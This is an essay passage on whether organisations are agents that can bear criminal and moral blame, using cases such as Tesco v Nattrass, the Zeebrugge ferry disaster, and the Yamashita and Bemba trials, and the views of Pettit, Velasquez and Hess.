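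The Court normally presumes, with rare exceptions, that the parts of a single firm act to maximise the firm's profits. That presumption looks generous for the airline that Hortaçsu and colleagues studied, whose departments failed to allow for one another's biases. A court would still be right to treat the airline as one competitor, because its pricing department doesn't own the money it brings in and the chief executive could reorganise it at any time. No one at the league can reorganise the Saints in that way. But the league has rules, officials and procedures for responding to new situations, so it might well count as a group agent for some purposes, such as changing the rules of the game, while remaining 32 separate actors when it sells logos.

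### Whose crime is the company's crime?

Many crimes require a guilty state of mind, which is a problem when the defendant is a company. Lord Haldane, a British judge, said in 1915 that a corporation "has no mind of its own any more than it has a body". Green, in *The story of corporate manslaughter*, describes how to show that a company had a guilty mind as one of the most difficult questions in English law. American and English courts both attributed a person's state of mind to the company, but they disagreed about which person's.

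American federal courts may hold a company criminally liable for the acts of almost any employee who was doing his job and meant, at least partly, to benefit the company. In 1909 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a railway company whose traffic managers had illegally given refunds to sugar shippers. It reasoned that most business passed through companies, and that if they were immune the government would have no effective way to stop such abuses.

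A company can be guilty of a crime even if the employee who committed it was defying his superiors. In the early 1970s an appeal court upheld Hilton Hotels' conviction after a purchasing agent in Portland, Oregon, threatened to stop buying from a supplier who would not contribute to a local fund for attracting conventions. His manager had told him not to make such threats, and he admitted that he had acted out of anger at the supplier's representative.

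In 1987 another appeal court allowed a jury to combine what different employees knew. A customer of the Bank of New England had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by handing over several smaller cheques at once, and the bank had not reported the withdrawals as the law required. The judge told the jury that the bank knew whatever its employees together knew, so if one knew about the withdrawals and another about the reporting rule, the bank knew both. This comes close to treating the bank as an agent with knowledge that no single member has. The evidence also suggested that some employees had deliberately ignored the problem, so the bank might have lost anyway.

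English courts looked for the company's "directing mind and will". The leading case is the House of Lords' *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1971). In September 1969 a poster at a Tesco shop in Northwich offered giant packets of Radiant washing powder for 2s. 11d., a shilling below the usual price. The reduced packets had sold out the evening before, and an assistant had filled the shelf with ordinary ones. She had not told the manager, who wrote "All special offers O.K." in his record book without checking. A customer could find only full-price packets, bought one and complained.

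Tesco had a defence if it could show that the offence was due to "another person" and that it had itself taken all reasonable care. It had sent the shop manager on courses, given him a manual, and appointed a branch inspector, an area controller and a regional director between him and the board. The magistrates accepted that this system was proper, but convicted Tesco because they thought its own manager could not be "another person". The House of Lords quashed the conviction. The board had not handed responsibility for the system over to the manager, so his carelessness was not the company's.

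This is a version of the view that an organisation is an extension of its head. The judges discussed Lord Denning's 1950s comparison of a company to a human body, with the directors as its brain and the ordinary employees as its hands. Unexpectedly, they used it to find the company innocent of what its employees did wrong while doing its work, because its directors had taken care. In May 1971, according to Hansard (1971), the record of parliamentary debates, a member of parliament complained that nobody had imagined that a large firm could escape "simply by blaming one of its managers". The minister replied that the decision had not significantly weakened the Act.

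### A ferry with its doors open

The search for a directing mind worked badly where several people each made a mistake. On 6 March 1987 the *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, and water poured onto the car deck. The assistant bosun, whose job was to close the doors, was asleep in his cabin. The officer who was supposed to check them had left for the bridge, where company instructions required officers to be about fifteen minutes before sailing. The captain could not see the doors, and the company's practice was to assume that all was well unless someone reported a problem. A sister ship had sailed with its doors open in 1983, also because an assistant bosun had fallen asleep, but without disaster. In 1985 managers had dismissed a captain's suggestion of a warning light on the bridge. The company fitted such lights within days of the disaster.

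Prosecutors charged the company and seven people with manslaughter. The judge accepted that a company could commit this crime, but in 1990 he stopped the case against it because there was not enough evidence that any one person senior enough to count as its directing mind had been guilty. He refused to add together the faults of several people to make the company guilty. A company as small as the furniture workshop would not have had this protection, because its owner makes the rules and supervises the work herself, so her carelessness would have counted as the company's.

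Size could protect a company even when its top executives were the suspects. In 2018 a High Court judge held that the chief executive and finance director of Barclays were not the bank's directing mind in a deal they had worked on, because the board and one of its committees had kept the final say. Taylor Wessing's *Law Commission paper on corporate criminal responsibility* (2023) describes the decision as the culmination of a series of cases that narrowed the directing-mind principle. According to Mondaq's *Reforming corporate criminal liability*, a board could make someone else part of the directing mind only by giving that person "full discretion" to act without its instructions. Barclays was harder to convict because its board kept formal authority while leaving executives to run the bank.

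Parliament dealt with deaths separately, in the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007. Since the Act came into force in 2008, an organisation has been guilty if the way it managed its activities caused a death and fell far below what could reasonably be expected, provided senior managers played a substantial part in the failure. Prosecutors no longer have to find one guilty person at the top. But the first company convicted, in 2011, was a small firm with a single director, so it might well have been convicted under the old law too.

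Large or complex cases remain slow. In late 2026 prosecutors charged two companies with corporate manslaughter over the 2016 collapse of a boiler house at Didcot power station, which killed four demolition workers. Yakutina, in *Fatal Didcot Power Station collapse leads to criminal charges*, reports that they also charged five individuals with various offences and that the first hearing is due in February 2027. IBTimes UK's *Police Build £2M Replica of Grenfell Tower* (2026) reports that prosecutors were considering evidence against 54 people and 20 organisations over the 2017 Grenfell Tower fire in London. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Grenfell Prosecutors Face Difficult Path From Inquiry To Trial* expect difficulty because there are many possible defendants, with complicated chains of responsibility between them.

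### From the directing mind to the senior manager

In 2022 the Law Commission, which advises the government on reforming English law, set out ten options for other crimes. It rejected the American rule, according to Slaughter and May's *Adding to the patchwork rather than wholesale revolution*. Parliament had already made it an offence for a company to fail to prevent people acting for it from committing bribery or helping others evade tax, and it added fraud in 2023. A company can defend itself against these charges by showing that it had adequate procedures.

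The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 went further. From 26 December 2023, it made a company guilty of bribery, fraud, money laundering and some other economic crimes if a senior manager committed them while acting within their authority. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 extended this rule to every criminal offence, and covers conduct from 29 June 2026 onwards. A senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in running, or making decisions about, the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities. Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) suggests this could include regional managers and heads of divisions. Job titles do not matter, so the courts will have to look for something like Aghion and Tirole's real authority.

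The rules differ widely on whose conduct makes a company liable. The last column of the table shows how each rule would apply to a shop manager like the one in Northwich if he had committed fraud to bring in money for the company.

| Rule | Whose conduct counts | Do good precautions excuse the company? | Would a shop manager's fraud count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American employer liability | Any employee doing his job | No | Yes |
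| English directing mind | The board and those with its full discretion | Not in general | No |
| Failure to prevent (Britain) | Anyone acting for the company | Yes | Yes |
| Senior manager (Britain) | Those running a substantial part of the business | No | Probably not |

Tesco had several hundred shops, so one shop would hardly have been a substantial part of its business. The fraud would still count under the failure-to-prevent rule, but the company's offence would be its own failure to prevent the fraud, and a good prevention system would excuse the company.

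In one respect the new British rule is harsher than the American one, because the manager need not have meant to benefit the company. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) notes that a company can be liable even when it is the victim. If a finance director steals from her employer, the employer could in theory be guilty of the theft. This fits neither the view that the company is an extension of its head, since the shareholders and the board did not want the theft, nor the view that it is an agent in its own right. Prosecutors would probably not think such a case worth bringing. In May 2026 Slaughter and May reported that prosecutors had not yet brought any case under the 2023 version of the rule.

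The senior-manager rule would not have helped much in the ferry case. The 2026 Act lets a court look for a guilty mind further down the hierarchy, but a prosecutor would still need one senior manager who had committed manslaughter, and in 1990 the fault seemed to be spread among many people.

### What a commander answers for

Military law starts with the individual. A soldier who murders a prisoner is personally guilty, and orders are no excuse if they were obviously unlawful. His state may also owe compensation, because the Hague Convention of 1907 makes a state responsible for everything its armed forces do. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior who did not order the crime can be liable for failing to stop or punish it.

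The best-known early case is that of General Tomoyuki Yamashita, who took command of Japanese forces in the Philippines in October 1944. Over the following months his troops killed thousands of civilians, many of them in the battle for Manila. An American military commission tried him after the war. The charge was that he had failed to control his men, so the prosecution did not have to show that he had ordered the killings. Yamashita replied that American attacks had wrecked his communications, and that he had told his forces to leave Manila but the naval troops there had stayed and fought. The commission sentenced him to death. The US Supreme Court let the verdict stand in February 1946, considering only whether the commission had the right to try him on such a charge, not whether the evidence proved it. The army hanged him that month. Justice Frank Murphy objected in dissent that the Americans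 had done all they could to destroy Yamashita's control over his army and were now condemning him for not having it.

Later courts took this objection seriously. International tribunals now require proof that the accused was the superior of those who committed the crimes, knew or had reason to know about them, and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. A superior must have had effective control, which means the practical ability to prevent the crimes or punish the offenders. Rank is neither necessary nor sufficient. In 1998 the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted one man who had run the Čelebići prison camp, although his formal appointment was unclear, and acquitted a more prominent officer who had not had control of the camp.

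A commander with effective control over troops is not answerable for everything they do. Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician with his own army, sent about 1,500 men into the neighbouring Central African Republic in 2002 to help its president resist a coup. They murdered, raped and looted. In 2016 the International Criminal Court convicted Bemba as their commander and sentenced him to 18 years in prison. Its appeal judges acquitted him in June 2018, by three votes to two. The majority held that the trial judges had convicted him partly over acts outside the charges. They also thought the trial judges were wrong to find that he had not taken all reasonable measures to prevent or punish the crimes. Bemba had set up an inquiry, his forces had put a few soldiers on trial, and he had written to the Central African authorities. The majority thought the trial judges had given too little weight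 to the difficulty of investigating troops in a foreign country.

The majority didn't decide whether Bemba had effective control, so the appeal left that test unchanged. Critics feared that the judgment would benefit commanders who stay far away or order inquiries for show. People made a similar complaint about large companies after Tesco's case, since there too a head who sets up a system of supervision can escape the consequences when it fails. But a commander is punished for his own failure to act on people whose conduct he could have changed, which is easier to reconcile with ordinary ideas of guilt than the American rule that a company is guilty whenever its employee is. Because the failure is the commander's own, command responsibility is little evidence of whether an army is one agent.

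### Can an organisation deserve blame?

Pettit thinks an organisation can deserve blame in its own right. If it can commit itself to honouring a ten-year guarantee, it can also recognise when it has broken its word, and others can fairly complain to it. In *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007), he argues that a group agent can meet all three conditions for responsibility that List also uses.

Pettit argues that a company can meet the condition of controlling what it does, even though only its employees act. He compares it to a sealed flask of boiling water. When the flask bursts, one particular molecule breaks the glass, but the heat of the water made it almost certain that some molecule would. Similarly, a company can arrange matters so that someone or other will do a thing. The employee who does it controls whether he is the one to do it, and the company controls whether it gets done, so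 both can be responsible. At the ferry company, the instructions, the lack of reports and the missing warning light had made it likely that some crew would one day sail with the doors open, as one had in 1983.

Pettit also argues that blaming only individuals sometimes leaves out part of the responsibility, because members may have been blamelessly ignorant, under pressure, or only a small part of the cause. Suppose, going beyond the facts of the ferry, that one careful manager wrote the instruction about being on the bridge early when ships carried more officers. Another let captains assume all was well unless told otherwise, because reports were distracting them. A third cut the number of officers on a route where loading seemed easy. None of them could reasonably have known what the other two had done, and everybody on board followed the rules. On Pettit's view, the company would still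 be to blame if it could have checked whether its rules fitted together but failed to do so, even though no member was at fault.

The philosopher Manuel Velasquez denies this. In *Why Corporations Are Not Morally Responsible for Anything They Do* (1983), he argues that someone is responsible for an act only if he formed the intention and carried it out with his own body. In a company, employees perform the acts and do so on their own intentions, while the company has intentions only in a figurative sense. David Rönnegard, in *The Fallacy of Corporate Moral Agency* (2015), adds that even if a company could have intentions it would lack autonomy, because people decide which intentions its procedures will produce. Velasquez also fears that blaming the company shields the guilty and hurts the innocent, since shareholders and perhaps employees pay any fine, and most of them did nothing wrong.

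Velasquez and Rönnegard can explain the actual ferry case better than one might expect. The managers who dismissed the warning light knew that captains were asking for it, and other people's carelessness doesn't reduce their fault. The individual faults also don't have to add up to something as terrible as the deaths, because a moment's inattention can kill a hundred people or nobody, and responsibility isn't a fixed quantity that someone must bear. In the invented version, Velasquez and Rönnegard can say that the deaths were an awful accident, and that the company should compensate the families even though no one deserves blame.

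But the argument about intentions doesn't settle a case like this, since nobody intended the harm in either version and the question is whether someone should have noticed the danger. If checking the rules was one manager's job, he should have. If it was nobody's job, the fault may lie with whoever designed the company, who may be long dead, or with the directors who could have created such a job, though it isn't clear that they had any reason to think of it. Pettit's view does better here because he can say what should have happened differently. The company received reports, held reviews and changed its rules on other matters, so it could have caught this danger too. Whether that makes the company blameworthy or just badly designed depends on what blame is.

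### Does blame require the capacity to feel?

The philosopher P. F. Strawson held that to blame people is to respond with feelings such as resentment and indignation, which express how much their good or ill will matters to us. Altner (2022), in *Group Agency, Constitutivism and Responsibility*, points out that anyone who applies this to companies must hold that a company can have a good or ill will. His example is Samsung, which recalled a new phone in 2016. The head of its American business signed newspaper advertisements that read "we are truly sorry". The executive may have had nothing to do with the phone's design, and his sorrow would have meant little unless the company changed how it worked.

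Critics such as the legal scholar Amy Sepinwall argue that it makes no sense to blame an organisation, because blame is meant to make the wrongdoer feel guilt and an organisation can't feel anything. Lord Thurlow is supposed to have made a similar complaint in the eighteenth century, that a corporation had no soul to damn and no body to kick. List, who defends group agency, also doubts that companies have conscious experience, so the dispute is mostly about whether a company needs it to be a proper target of blame.

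Kendy Hess thinks a corporation can be a moral agent without being conscious. In an early argument for this view, she relies on corporations' ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. In *Corporate Crocodile Tears?* (2017), she and Gunnar Björnsson similarly argue that guilt matters because of the role it plays. A guilty person recognises that she has done wrong, gives that recognition weight in later decisions, makes amends and tries not to do it again. A company can do all this through its members and procedures. If it does so reliably, and not only under public scrutiny, it has something that plays the same role as guilt, whether or not it feels anything.

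On this account, the warning lights are ambiguous evidence, since the ferry company may have fitted them within days because it recognised its fault or because it feared the public inquiry. Better evidence would be whether its managers began to listen to captains who complained about other dangers that the newspapers had not reported. An observer could in principle find that out, which is an advantage of Hess's view over one that requires us to settle whether a company has feelings. Her critics can reply that the families of the dead wanted more than a safer company, because they also wanted the people responsible to feel what they had done, and a company cannot feel that.

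A harder case for Hess is a company that can't respond to moral reasons because nobody built it to. Altner describes groups that are perfectly rational but value only one thing. Suppose a ferry company's rules allowed managers to spend money on safety only when an accident would cost more, and gave them no way to raise any other objection. It would have kept refusing the light for as long as refusing was cheaper. On Hess's account, it might be unfit for blame because it couldn't respond to moral reasons, which is also what made it dangerous. The people who wrote its rules and the owners who kept them could not then share the blame with the company.
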